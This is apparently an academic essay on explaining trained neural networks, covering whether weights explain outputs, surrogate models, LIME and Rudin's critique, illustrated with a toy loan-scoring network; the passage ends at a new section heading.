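# Can a model explain itself? Explaining a trained neural network that is also used as a model of the world

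## Phenomenon, network and learned model: what there is to explain

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs are close to the recorded answers. A deep network arranges this computation in several layers. People use trained networks as models. For example, a bank may use one to judge who will repay a loan, and a biologist may use one to predict the structure of a protein. But networks are hard to understand, and researchers in explainable AI, or XAI, try to explain the networks themselves. People therefore use a network to explain something else while also needing an explanation of the network. In older sciences, scientists mostly used a model to explain a separate phenomenon, meaning the part of the world that the model is about (philosophers also call it the target system).

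Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, write out a small case, a three-layer network that predicts the mathematics grades of pupils in Portuguese schools:

h(x) = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

Here x is the list of numbers describing one pupil, such as age, parents' education and the grade in Portuguese. The first layer multiplies x by a table of weights W₁, adds a list of offsets b₁ and applies a fixed function σ₁ to each result, which typically turns negative numbers into zero. The other two layers each do the same to the previous layer's output, and the last one outputs the predicted grade. Training repeatedly measures how far the predicted grades are from the real ones and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

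### Three things called a model

The word "model" can refer to three different things here. The *trained network* is the architecture and its trained weights, which we can inspect. The *learned function* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network computes, regardless of how it does so. The *learned model* is the internal organisation, if any, that the network uses to represent parts of the phenomenon.

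Two different trained networks can compute the same function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this for a two-layer linear network, whose output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the activity in the middle layer but leaves every output the same, because the two Qs cancel. This gave them enough freedom to choose weights for which a plot of the middle-layer activity had the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task. They also found that networks that tolerate random changes to their weights have far less of this freedom, and that the internal activity of such networks has to reflect the task.

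*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares two even smaller systems, each with four noisy units. In the first, every unit reads the other three. In the second, the units form a chain and each copies the one before it. In both systems, the output equals the input from two time steps earlier with probability 0.577616, for all 16 starting states. But a measure of how far the units work as an integrated whole gives 0.28 bits for the first system and zero for the chain.

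Two networks can be equally accurate without having learned the same function. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy but gave different answers on 2.7% of cases. If a bank used two such networks to screen loan applicants, they would be right about equally often but would disagree about which applicants to reject.

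The learned model is the hardest of the three to define. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) refuse to infer one from good performance, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would not help to say that the program has a model of the game. Their criterion compares two routes from the world to a description of it. For a robot vacuum cleaner in a living room, one route marks the robot's position directly on a floor plan. The other passes the camera image through the early layers of the robot's network, then applies a simple function to the internal activity to get a position. If both routes give the same position, the activity contains a world model. The function has to be simple (linear, for instance), because a complicated enough function could compute the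 position by itself. Li and colleagues count the world model as learned only if no equally simple function could get the position directly from the camera image. Whether real networks meet standards of this kind is unsettled, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) calls the findings mixed.

### A refused loan

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, modern discussion of explanation begins with the work of Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. They called the sentence that describes what needs explaining the *explanandum*, and the sentences that account for it the *explanans*. In work on machine learning, the explanandum is usually the thing to be explained rather than a sentence describing it, and the explanans is whatever explains it.

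Much confusion comes from not specifying what is to be explained. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, list three candidates: the network's prediction, the real outcome it predicts, and some element inside the network. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, adds that one may want to explain a single prediction or the entire function. The phrase "black box" is also ambiguous. Boge notes in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that it may refer to details of the network or of its outcomes. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, reviewed nine papers that try to match the internals of networks to human concepts, and found the literature ambiguous about whether the goal is to understand the network or to give people explanations they can act on.

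Suppose a bank trains a network on its past loans to predict from an applicant's details whether they will repay or default. The network then refuses a new applicant. She or the bank can ask three questions. Why did the network refuse her? Why would she default? Why do the network's refusals track defaults?

Suppose she has changed address three times in two years, and the network's output depends heavily on changes of address. Then the moves explain the refusal. But moving house need not make anybody default. Perhaps she works in insecure jobs, which force her to move and also leave her short of money. In that case, insecure work would explain a default. The success of the refusals needs a separate explanation. Among the bank's past customers, insecure work caused both the moves and the defaults, so the network could learn to treat moves as a sign of default.

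Mixing up the questions leads to bad advice. If she stays at one address for two years, the network may well accept her even though her risk of default is unchanged. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) tested this sort of advice. In three settings, people could get accepted by changing an input that indicated the outcome without causing it, and two methods that aim at acceptance brought almost no improvement in the outcome. Advice designed for improvement did improve the outcome, but required more effort. In another setting, where every input was a cause of the outcome, one of the acceptance methods achieved improvement too. So the first two questions can have the same answer, but only under a condition on the world that nobody can check by looking at the network alone.

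None of the three questions is about whether the bank was right to refuse. Answering that would require a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision. Freiesleben and König distinguish this from an explanation, which gives the actual reasons.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, supply a convenient notation. Let f be the phenomenon, seen as a function from an applicant's circumstances to what happens. Let h be the trained network that approximates f, and g an explanation that describes h. The three form a chain,

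f ← h ← g

in which each arrow points from the thing that approximates to the thing approximated. (Other authors use the letters differently; Páez and Li and colleagues both write f for the network.) *Reliability* is how well the outputs of h match what happens in the world. *Faithfulness* is how accurately g describes what h does. The two vary independently, since someone can describe a hopeless network with perfect accuracy, or an excellent one badly. The question about the refusal concerns h, the question about the default concerns f, and the question about tracking concerns the arrow between them. Neither reliability nor faithfulness registers how f brings its outcomes about, and Oh and Jin build their main argument on that gap.

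### Four asymmetries of ordinary modelling

Nguyen and Frigg's *Scientific Representation* illustrates ordinary modelling with a model ship in a towing tank. The ship represents an ocean liner, and the relation between them is asymmetric in several respects. A trained network complicates each of these asymmetries, some more than others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any theory of the subject to account for the direction of representation. A photograph represents the cracks in an aeroplane's wing, but not the other way round. The same is true of a bank's network, h, which represents defaults but is not represented by them. However, h is now also the target of a representation, because h is about f, and g is about h. Here g is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a network so that people can understand it. Páez, in *Understanding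 with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, regards this as a real novelty, because even the crudest model in physics or economics has some part of the world as its target, whereas a surrogate model's target is another model.

Networks also differ from traditional models in how they represent a phenomenon. In the traditional models that Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind, each element stands for something. The researcher in their example first fits a straight line to the pupils' results and gets 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is the Portuguese grade measured from its average. Here 10.46 is the expected mathematics grade of a pupil with an average Portuguese grade, and 0.77 is the strength of the association between the two subjects. Her network cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9 (not all of this is due to the architecture, since the network also uses all the other attributes),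 but none of its weights can be interpreted in this way. On their view, only the network as a whole represents the pupils' grades.

Explanation, too, has a direction in ordinary modelling. In the standard example, a flagpole casts a shadow whose length equals the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so with the sun at 45 degrees a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. One can calculate either length from the other, and both calculations satisfy Hempel's conditions for an explanation. Yet the pole's height explains the shadow's length, but not the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wesley Salmon attributed this difference to the fact that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

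A trained network and the phenomenon it models can each help explain the other. The bank hopes to learn about defaults from the network, but past defaults also partly explain the network's weights. Once in use, the network can also change the phenomenon. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant who looks risky, which makes default more likely. The paper's simplest formal example, a biased coin, can be adapted to loans with some made-up numbers. Suppose that a group of borrowers would default with probability 0.70 if predictions had no effect, and that the real risk rises by a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 0.5. A network trained on old data predicts 0.70, and its use raises the real risk to 0.74. After the bank retrains it, the network predicts 0.74, and the real risk rises to 0.748.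 With further retraining, the prediction and the real risk both settle at 0.75. The network then looks perfectly reliable for this group, although its own use causes 0.05 of the risk it predicts.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, think the bank might solve this particular problem by making its predictions conditional on the interest rate. They think it is harder to deal with customers who change their payment patterns to suit the model, because this breaks the correlations the network learned. (A bank that refuses people outright has a different problem, because it never finds out whether they would have defaulted.) In such cases an honest answer to the question about the default has to mention h.

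Salmon's diagnosis may also fail for questions about the network alone. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that machine-learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, not causal ones. If so, something other than causes must determine the direction of an explanation of why these inputs give this output. The argument seems strongest for the learned function, but a trained network running on a computer is a physical process that engineers can interfere with, so a causal reading seems natural there.

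A model is normally simpler than its phenomenon, and that simplicity is useful. Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges both satirised mapmakers who produce a map as large as the country, which the public then abandons. The bank's network is simpler than its phenomenon, since a list of numbers about an applicant leaves out nearly all of her life, but it is still too complicated for anyone to take in, so the benefit of simplicity is lost. Sullivan (2022) observes that simple idealised models seem to give more understanding than opaque and complex ones, and that a growing number of scientists still choose the opaque ones. She denies that complexity prevents understanding, and argues that the main obstacle is a lack of evidence for the link between model and phenomenon, which is the arrow from h to f in the notation above.

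The last asymmetry concerns access. Engineers study the small ship because they can measure it at leisure, then apply the results to the liner. Philosophers call this surrogative reasoning, and it appears to need a model that people can follow. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* raises the worry that models seem to provide understanding of their targets only if they are themselves understandable. A network's owner can print every weight, but in the grades network, a high value of a single weight may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the others. The loan applicant may be easier to study than the network, since a loan officer can ask her about her job.

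### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Philosophical argument can establish which steps from g to f are valid for any network, but not whether a particular network contains a learned model. Mathematical proofs can show, under stated assumptions, when an explanation must go beyond anything the network determines. In a controlled comparison, researchers hold one network fixed and pose the question about h and the question about f separately. If the answers differ, the distinction between the two explananda matters in practice. Researchers can also search inside a network for the internal organisation that Li and colleagues define, and alter it to test whether the outputs depend on it. Language models can describe their own workings, and experiments can compare such a description with what a second model would say from the same training and information. If the first model did better,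 that would mean h can help to produce its own g. Studies of lending, medicine and other decisions about people can show whether an explanation is useful to the person it concerns, who is likely to want to know both why she was refused and what her prospects are.

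## Do a network's own weights explain what it does?

The most literal way for a network to explain itself would be for its owner to hand over the network. The bank could give the refused applicant a file containing every weight, along with the numbers it entered about her, and tell her that these completely account for the refusal. In the notation f ← h ← g, the explanation g would be h itself, so it would be perfectly faithful. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as an explanation, and their dispute rests on the older question of whether a thing can represent itself.

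### Can a thing represent itself?

Nothing resembles a network more closely than the network itself, but if the philosopher Nelson Goodman was right, that does not make it a representation of itself. His *Languages of Art* (1968), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) describes as a turning point in the analytic approach to art, argues against the theory that a picture represents whatever it resembles. If a portrait resembles its sitter, then the sitter resembles the portrait, but the sitter does not represent the portrait. A portrait also resembles itself as closely as possible, yet it does not normally represent itself. Goodman also observed, according to Florida International University's lecture notes *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, that paintings resemble other paintings more than they resemble things in the world. He concluded that no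 degree of resemblance is enough for representation, because a picture represents its object by standing for it, as a symbol does.

Suárez makes a similar case about science in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*. In his example, an engineer's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge represents the bridge but not itself. The bridge is also an emblem of Edinburgh, but that does not make the graph a representation of Edinburgh. Likewise, in f ← h ← g, if g represents the network and the network represents loan defaults, it does not follow that g represents loan defaults.

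These arguments are weaker than they may look. Suárez calls representation non-reflexive, meaning that a thing does not automatically represent itself, but he does not rule out that it could. For A to represent B in science, he requires that people use A in a way that directs them to B, and that A allow competent and informed users to draw specific inferences about B. Neither condition requires A and B to be different things. An engineer who runs the bank's network on invented applicants to find out how it will treat real ones is arguably using it to represent itself. So self-representation seems possible, but it needs a user with a purpose, and a thing's exact likeness to itself is not enough.

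In 1945, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that the best material model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arturo Rosenblueth Quotes*). In the same article, they describe abstraction as replacing part of the universe with a model of similar but simpler structure. The same cat is not simpler, so it doesn't fit that description. *Advancing One Health Toxicology Through the Common Carp (Cyprinus carpio) Model* explains that a model that captures every variable is as complex as its target. It adds that even the same cat works only if it is the same cat at the same time, because living things change.

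*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) concludes that scientists have to build proxies because an exact replica of a natural system is unattainable. This reason doesn't apply to trained networks, because anyone who has the file can make an exact copy in seconds, and the weights stay the same until somebody changes them. The copy is excellent for experiments, since whatever an engineer finds out about it is also true of the original, but it is just as hard to follow. Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark therefore holds for networks only if a model is meant for testing rather than understanding.

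An object can convey something about itself, as when a swatch of cloth in a furniture shop shows customers its own colour, texture and weave. Goodman called this exemplification, and the philosopher Catherine Elgin later applied the idea to science. An object exemplifies a property if it has the property and also refers to it. *Art Paper*, an essay on Goodman, points out that the swatch does not exemplify its size. Customers don't use the size of the swatch to judge the size of a sofa.

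A network can exemplify its own properties in this way. For example, the bank could run the applicant's details through the network twice, once with her three changes of address and once with none, and show her both outputs. The pair is a sample of how the network responds to changes of address. The full file of weights also has this property, along with every other property of the network, but nothing in the file singles it out. The bank has to choose which runs to show, and most of the explanatory value comes from that choice.

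### Deducing a decision from the weights

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that networks are already explainable, however complicated they are. They start from Hempel's deductive-nomological account, on which we explain something by deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a law or something like a law. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolls across a flat table by saying that magnets attract ferrous metals and that somebody has brought a magnet near. If we replaced the simple law with detailed laws of magnetic force and motion, and added the friction of the table and the initial distance of the magnet, the explanation would be harder to understand, but we could still deduce the ball's movement from it. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that adding complexity does not make a phenomenon less explainable, which they call the indefeasibility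 thesis. They also argue for it on a statistical, a causal and a mechanistic account of explanation.

They do not claim that every change to an explanation is harmless. If someone explains why salt dissolves and adds that the salt was hexed, the explanation is worse but still works. If the premises instead state that only hexed salt dissolves, the explanation fails because that premise is false.

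Their main example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to judge the density of breast tissue in mammograms. It agreed with expert radiologists on 77% of test images when sorting them into four categories, and on 87% when it only had to separate dense from non-dense tissue. In clinical use the figures were 90% and 94%. The network has 18 layers and some 11 million weights. To explain why it put a particular image in a particular category, one lists the architecture, all the weights and the numerical values of the pixels, adds the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable category, and deduces the result. (Their own list of premises includes the output value, which would make the deduction circular, but it is not needed.)

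It is easier to see what such a deduction achieves with a network small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that a bank uses a network with two inputs, the monthly income that an applicant declares, x₁, and the income that appears in her bank statements, x₂, both in thousands of euros. It has two hidden units, a₁ and a₂, and one output, the score y:

a₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂)

a₂ = max(0, 4x₂ − 4x₁)

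y = 0.5a₁ + 0.25a₂

The bank refuses anybody with a score above 0.8. An applicant declares 3, but her statements show 2. The first unit gives 6 − 4 = 2. The second gives 8 − 12 = −4, which the maximum turns into 0. The score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1, so the bank refuses her. The refusal follows with certainty from the six weights, the two inputs, the network's layout and the bank's threshold. With 11 million weights, the deduction would be just as valid, but nobody could follow it.

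Erasmus and colleagues accept that last point. They argue that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation of it, but that people can have an explanation they do not understand. Understanding depends on the person, so what is clear to an engineer may not be clear to a radiologist, and complexity can prevent it. Developers who complain that accurate networks are less explainable should therefore call them less understandable. Erasmus and colleagues' remedy is interpretation, which means turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand. Their example is a network that computes the absolute value of a number, |x|. Anyone who only cares about positive inputs can replace it with the function that returns x unchanged. Similarly, for applicants who declare at least as much as their statements show, the bank's network reduces to y = x₁ − x₂.

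Some philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, hold that an explanation has to suit the audience that asks for it. On this view, 11 million numbers explain nothing to a patient. The dispute is partly about what the word "explanation" means, and Erasmus and colleagues have a fair reason for their usage, since it separates a question about the network from a question about its users. But it also makes the standard for "explainable" so easy to meet that a hospital could satisfy a demand for explainable AI without telling anybody anything useful.

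Complexity may matter on some accounts of explanation, even setting the audience aside. The philosopher Philip Kitcher held that scientists explain by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Yunus Prasetya objected in 2022 that the indefeasibility thesis is false on this account. Erasmus and Brunet wrote a reply, which Páez thinks depends on their earlier defence of deduction. Prasetya's objection has some intuitive force, since a list of 11 million separate numbers does not look like a few patterns.

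Deduction also brings back the flagpole problem, since one can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow without explaining the height. Suppose someone knows the weights, the score of 1, the 2 in the bank statements and that the first unit was active. They can deduce that the applicant declared 3, but her score does not explain why she declared that amount. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that Hempel's account faces problems of this kind and that a causal account might help with them. A deduction from the weights can therefore be part of an explanation of the refusal, but not simply because it is a deduction.

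### Páez's objections

Páez argues that the claim that opaque networks are explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always truthfully say what produced it. (Philosophers call the requirement that an explanation be true *factivity*.) He gives several reasons, some better than others.

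One objection is that a network's weights contain no general law. Hempel denied that a finite list of particular facts could count as a law, and Páez considers a trained network to be just such a list. The six numbers in the bank's network are particular facts, but the formula they define holds for every pair of incomes, including pairs no applicant has presented. Unlike a summary of past cases, it also gives the score the applicant would have received if she had declared 2.5, which is 0.5, low enough for acceptance. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Páez himself compares machine-learning models to laws of nature because they admit infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs.

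He is still right that the formula is not a law of nature, since it describes one artefact and its copies, and Hempel wanted laws that mention no particular object. That counts against using Hempel's account for networks, but much less against the explanation itself, because people routinely explain an artefact's behaviour by its particular construction. For example, a mechanic who explains why a car will not start refers to that engine and its flat battery.

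In an earlier article, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez also relies on randomness. Many networks are not deterministic, he writes, because developers introduce randomness when they select data, train the network and evaluate it. But chance during training does not make the finished network random. Once its weights are fixed, the bank's network gives the same applicant the same score every time. In his later chapter, Páez grants that a trained model does not behave stochastically, and uses this to object to explaining its outputs statistically. Some systems draw random numbers while running, as many language models do when they choose the next word. Their owners can record these numbers and add them to the premises.

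His most important objection is that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because training does not determine them uniquely, so we could never know that an explanation citing particular weights was true. He is right that very different weights can fit the data equally well, and there are proofs of this in many cases. In the bank's network, we could change the weights into the first unit from 2 and −2 to 10 and −10, and the weight out of it from 0.5 to 0.1. Every score would stay the same, so someone who saw only the inputs and scores could not tell the two versions apart.

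But the bank can open the file and read the weights, so it does not have to infer them from the scores. Páez writes that there is no direct access to the hidden layers, which is wrong for the owner of a network. He confuses what the data determine with what the computer contains. The objection does hold for people outside the bank. An applicant who can only submit forms and receive decisions cannot check that the weights in an official explanation are the ones the bank used, and neither can a regulator without access to the file.

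Páez also points out that even someone who could see all the weights would not know how to interpret them. This is true of large networks, but it is a point about understanding, and Erasmus and colleagues have already conceded it.

The last objection is about causes. Erasmus and colleagues describe a network as units that send signals to each other, and say we can explain an output by tracing these causal processes. Páez replies that this is an analogy with biology. The units pass numbers to each other, whereas Salmon's causal account requires physical processes that carry some mark or structure through space and time. The computer's electronics do involve such processes, but each run may use different physical parts, and Páez sees no way to match the events in the hardware to the mathematical operations in the hidden layers.

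Programmers routinely match them. An engineer can use an ordinary debugging tool to pause the bank's network partway through a calculation, read the value of a₁ from memory and replace it. Changing a₁ from 2 to 0 lowers the applicant's score from 1 to 0, and the bank accepts her. Setting a₂ to 0 changes nothing, because it was already 0. So the first unit caused the rejection in this case. A different run may use different transistors, but the computer must keep track of where it stores each value to run the program.

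The philosopher James Woodward holds that x causes y if an intervention on x changes y, and the experiment with a₁ meets that standard. His account also removes the flagpole problem, because the applicant's score changes if she declares a different income, but her declared income stays the same if the engineer overwrites the score. Páez suggests that a theory like Woodward's would have suited Erasmus and colleagues better than the four they chose. They had declined to use it because it also includes criteria for how deep or satisfying an explanation is, which they wanted to keep separate from whether something is an explanation.

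Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, defends a causal reading against philosophers who doubt that networks are real mechanisms. He concedes that a description of a network is only a sketch of a mechanism, because it leaves out most physical details. But a computing system has parts with functions, and one can say what they do without saying what they are made of. His best evidence is work by Cammarata and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI on units that respond to curves in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. The researchers traced how earlier layers detect lines and combine them into curves, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to match their account. When shown the same artificial images, the handmade curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones, which would be unlikely if the account were only an analogy. However, the experiment covers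 one family of units in one network, and it does not show that every network divides into parts that people can describe.

Few objections remain to explaining an output by the weights and inputs, provided that one has the weight file and treats the calculation as a process one can intervene on. Hempel's account was a poor way to support this claim. Whether such an explanation is also a self-explanation depends on what it explains.

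### One output or the whole function

The refusal of one applicant is an event distinct from the network's weights. The weights were in the file before she applied, and they would have been the same if she had declared a different income and been accepted. The refusal depends on both the weights and her two numbers, so deducing it from them explains one thing by another, as explanations usually do. Similarly, a thermostat's wiring and the temperature of a room explain why the heating came on, but nobody would say the thermostat explains itself.

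Things are different if someone asks why the network gives the scores that it gives for all possible applicants. Páez notes that the four accounts in Erasmus and colleagues' article are about particular facts or events, so they do not cover this question. Suppose that the bank answers it by listing the six weights and the layout of the units. That list is a formula for the function, y = 0.5 max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂) + 0.25 max(0, 4x₂ − 4x₁). The bank's answer amounts to saying that the network computes this function because it computes this function. Here the network really would be explaining itself, but the explanation is empty. (Cynthia Rudin uses a related point against simplified substitutes for networks, arguing that a perfectly faithful one would make the original unnecessary.)

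The version with weights of 10, −10 and 0.1 complicates this, because it computes the same function in a slightly different way. Facts about the weights can still answer some narrower questions about the function. For example, they can explain why the network penalises applicants equally for overstating and understating their income. When an applicant overstates it, only the first unit is active, and it contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 point for every thousand euros of difference. When an applicant understates it, only the second unit is active, and it contributes 4 × 0.25 = 1 point. The penalties are equal because the two products are equal. The individual weights do not matter to this explanation, since 10 × 0.1 also gives 1 point.

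The same reasoning shows that the whole formula reduces to y = |x₁ − x₂|, the gap between the two incomes. This adds no information, because it follows from the weights by algebra, but it makes the score easier to predict. According to the philosopher Henk de Regt, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A loan officer who knows that the score is the gap can see at once that adding 500 euros to both incomes would leave it unchanged, while most people given only the six weights would have to work it out. So a pattern found in the weights can explain a good deal about the function, even though restating the weights explains nothing about it. Finding the pattern takes a few lines of algebra for a network of this size, but for one with 11 million weights, a short formula that captures the whole function may not exist.

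Other questions about the network need facts that are not in the file. The six numbers do not explain why training arrived at them and not at an equivalent set, which depends on the data, the starting values and the training procedure. They also do not explain why the scores are accurate, if they are. Erasmus and colleagues explain a network's accuracy by its training procedure and training data. Páez objects that citing a network's high accuracy as if it were a statistical law only repeats that the network is reliable, and does not explain how it reached a particular prediction. He is right, although Erasmus and colleagues were explaining the accuracy and not a single prediction. Neither view explains the accuracy by the weights alone. If people whose declared income differs from their bank statements default more often, that is a fact about borrowers, and the network could do exactly the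 same calculation if it were false.

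## Simpler models that stand in for the network

A surrogate model is a separate object from the network, so it can explain the network's scores in a way that a list of the network's weights cannot. The bank could train a short decision tree to imitate the network and show applicants the tree. The tree would then explain the network. In f ← h ← g, the surrogate g would stand in for the network h as a model ship in a towing tank stands in for an ocean liner.

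According to Páez, the developer's intentions determine which model represents the other, so the tree represents the network because somebody built it to inform people about the network.

### A decision tree for a diabetes model

A global surrogate is a simple model g whose output is close to the network's for all the inputs that matter:

g(x) ≈ h(x)

To build a simpler model g, a developer runs the network h on many inputs, records the outputs and trains g on them as if they were the correct answers. g copies only the outputs, unlike the replacement models that researchers build for the inner workings of language models. In the loan example, g is trained on which applicants h accepted, so it learns nothing directly about who repaid.

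Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, built a surrogate that philosophers still discuss. It stood in for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, rather than a neural network. The forest used 384 facts about each patient to classify their risk of type 2 diabetes as high or low. The surrogate was a single decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the patient is over 50. There were only 578 real patients, so few were left after several questions. At every branch, the algorithm therefore generated 1,000 artificial patients who would have reached it, ran them through the forest, and chose the question that best separated those the forest rated high-risk from those it rated low-risk. The extracted tree had 31 nodes.

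Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning then answered questions about the tree and about a rival surrogate, a list of if-then rules. The largest reported gap was on a question about which parts of the model applied to a certain group of patients, which 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. Students could read a surrogate correctly and still be wrong about the forest, so Bastani and colleagues also compared the surrogates' answers with the forest's. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four questions they could check, and the list's matched on three. Four questions is a small test, and the students were neither doctors nor patients.

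Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as being at low risk of diabetes. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. The forest and the patient records showed the same pattern, so it was not an artefact of the tree.

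However, the forest predicted diabetes poorly, so even a faithful picture of it describes a weak model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged patients who have the disease with the share of diseased patients it flags, was 0.24 out of 1. The extraction was also unstable. Two trees from repeated runs matched on average at 52% of their nodes when the algorithm generated 2,000 artificial patients per branch, and at 67% when it generated 20,000. Trees from an older method matched at 22% and 25%.

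Some of their other tests had trees imitate neural networks, with mixed results. On breast cancer data, a tree matched a network's predictions about as closely as it matched a forest's. On school grades, the mean squared difference between the tree's predictions and those of the model it imitated was 0.40 for a forest but 4.27 for a network. So a small tree can imitate some networks well, but not all of them.

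### LIME and a single decision

An applicant who wants to know why she was refused may not need an explanation of the whole network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a model only near a single case.

Suppose that a network sorts messages by topic and we want to explain one result. LIME makes many altered copies of the message by deleting words at random, and runs each copy through the network. It gives each copy z a weight that depends on its distance D from the original:

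π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

The number σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, because a small σ makes the weights fall off quickly. LIME then selects a few words and fits a linear model g to the network's outputs, choosing the coefficients that make this sum over all the copies as small as possible:

Σ π(z) (h(z) − g(z))²

The explanation is the short list of words with their coefficients. A positive coefficient means the word's presence raises the output. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. For a loan application, it can change the salary or the total debt, as *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes.

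The choice of σ matters a good deal, as we can see from the bank's small network, whose score is the gap between declared income and the income in the bank statements. The applicant declared 3 (thousand euros). Keep her statements at 2 and try seven declared incomes:

| Declared income | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Close to the applicant, each extra thousand euros declared adds exactly 1 point. With σ = 1, the weighted straight line through the seven scores has a slope of 0.92, which is nearly right. With σ = 3, the slope is 0.48, because people who understate their income now count for more, and for them the score falls as the declared figure rises. The reported influence of her declared income therefore drops by almost half, even though the network, the applicant and the seven copies are the same. Repeating the sampling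 can also produce a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation introduces sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier (again not a neural network) that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. In one message, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably have been less accurate on messages from elsewhere. A rough surrogate was enough to reveal this fault because it was large and a person could recognise it immediately.

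LIME cannot reveal some faults because it explains a network's label for an image by listing patches of that image. If a network labels photographs "retro" whenever they have a sepia tint, no list of patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole photograph.

### Must a surrogate be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" because a completely faithful surrogate would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. So if the network is still needed, the surrogate must misrepresent it somewhere. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models simple enough to need no surrogate.

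The argument confuses faithfulness to the function a network has learned with faithfulness to the network itself. The formula |x₁ − x₂| gives the same score as the bank's small network for every pair of incomes, so it equals the learned function but not the trained network. Rudin's practical point still holds, because the bank could replace the network with the formula. Nobody has such a formula for large networks, so a surrogate for one has to differ in its outputs too.

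A surrogate can be simpler than the network and still be accurate if it doesn't try to cover every case. "The bank refuses everybody who declares over 800 euros more than their statements show" is true without exception, although it leaves out the people who understate their income. Rudin's argument therefore applies to surrogates that give an output for every input, not to every explanation that is simpler than the network. She comes close to this view when she proposes that developers call their surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

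She also objects that we cannot trust a surrogate that agrees with the network 90% of the time, because it is wrong the other 10%. That doesn't follow, at least for the bank, which can run the applicant's details through both models and withhold the surrogate's explanation if the outputs differ.

Rudin's better objection is that a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs from inputs that the model never uses, and comparing outputs won't reveal this. COMPAS is a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that race influenced that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS does not appear to be linear. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that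 COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. The owner of a model can find out which inputs it uses by changing one at a time or reading the code, but outsiders often cannot.

### Surrogates as idealised models

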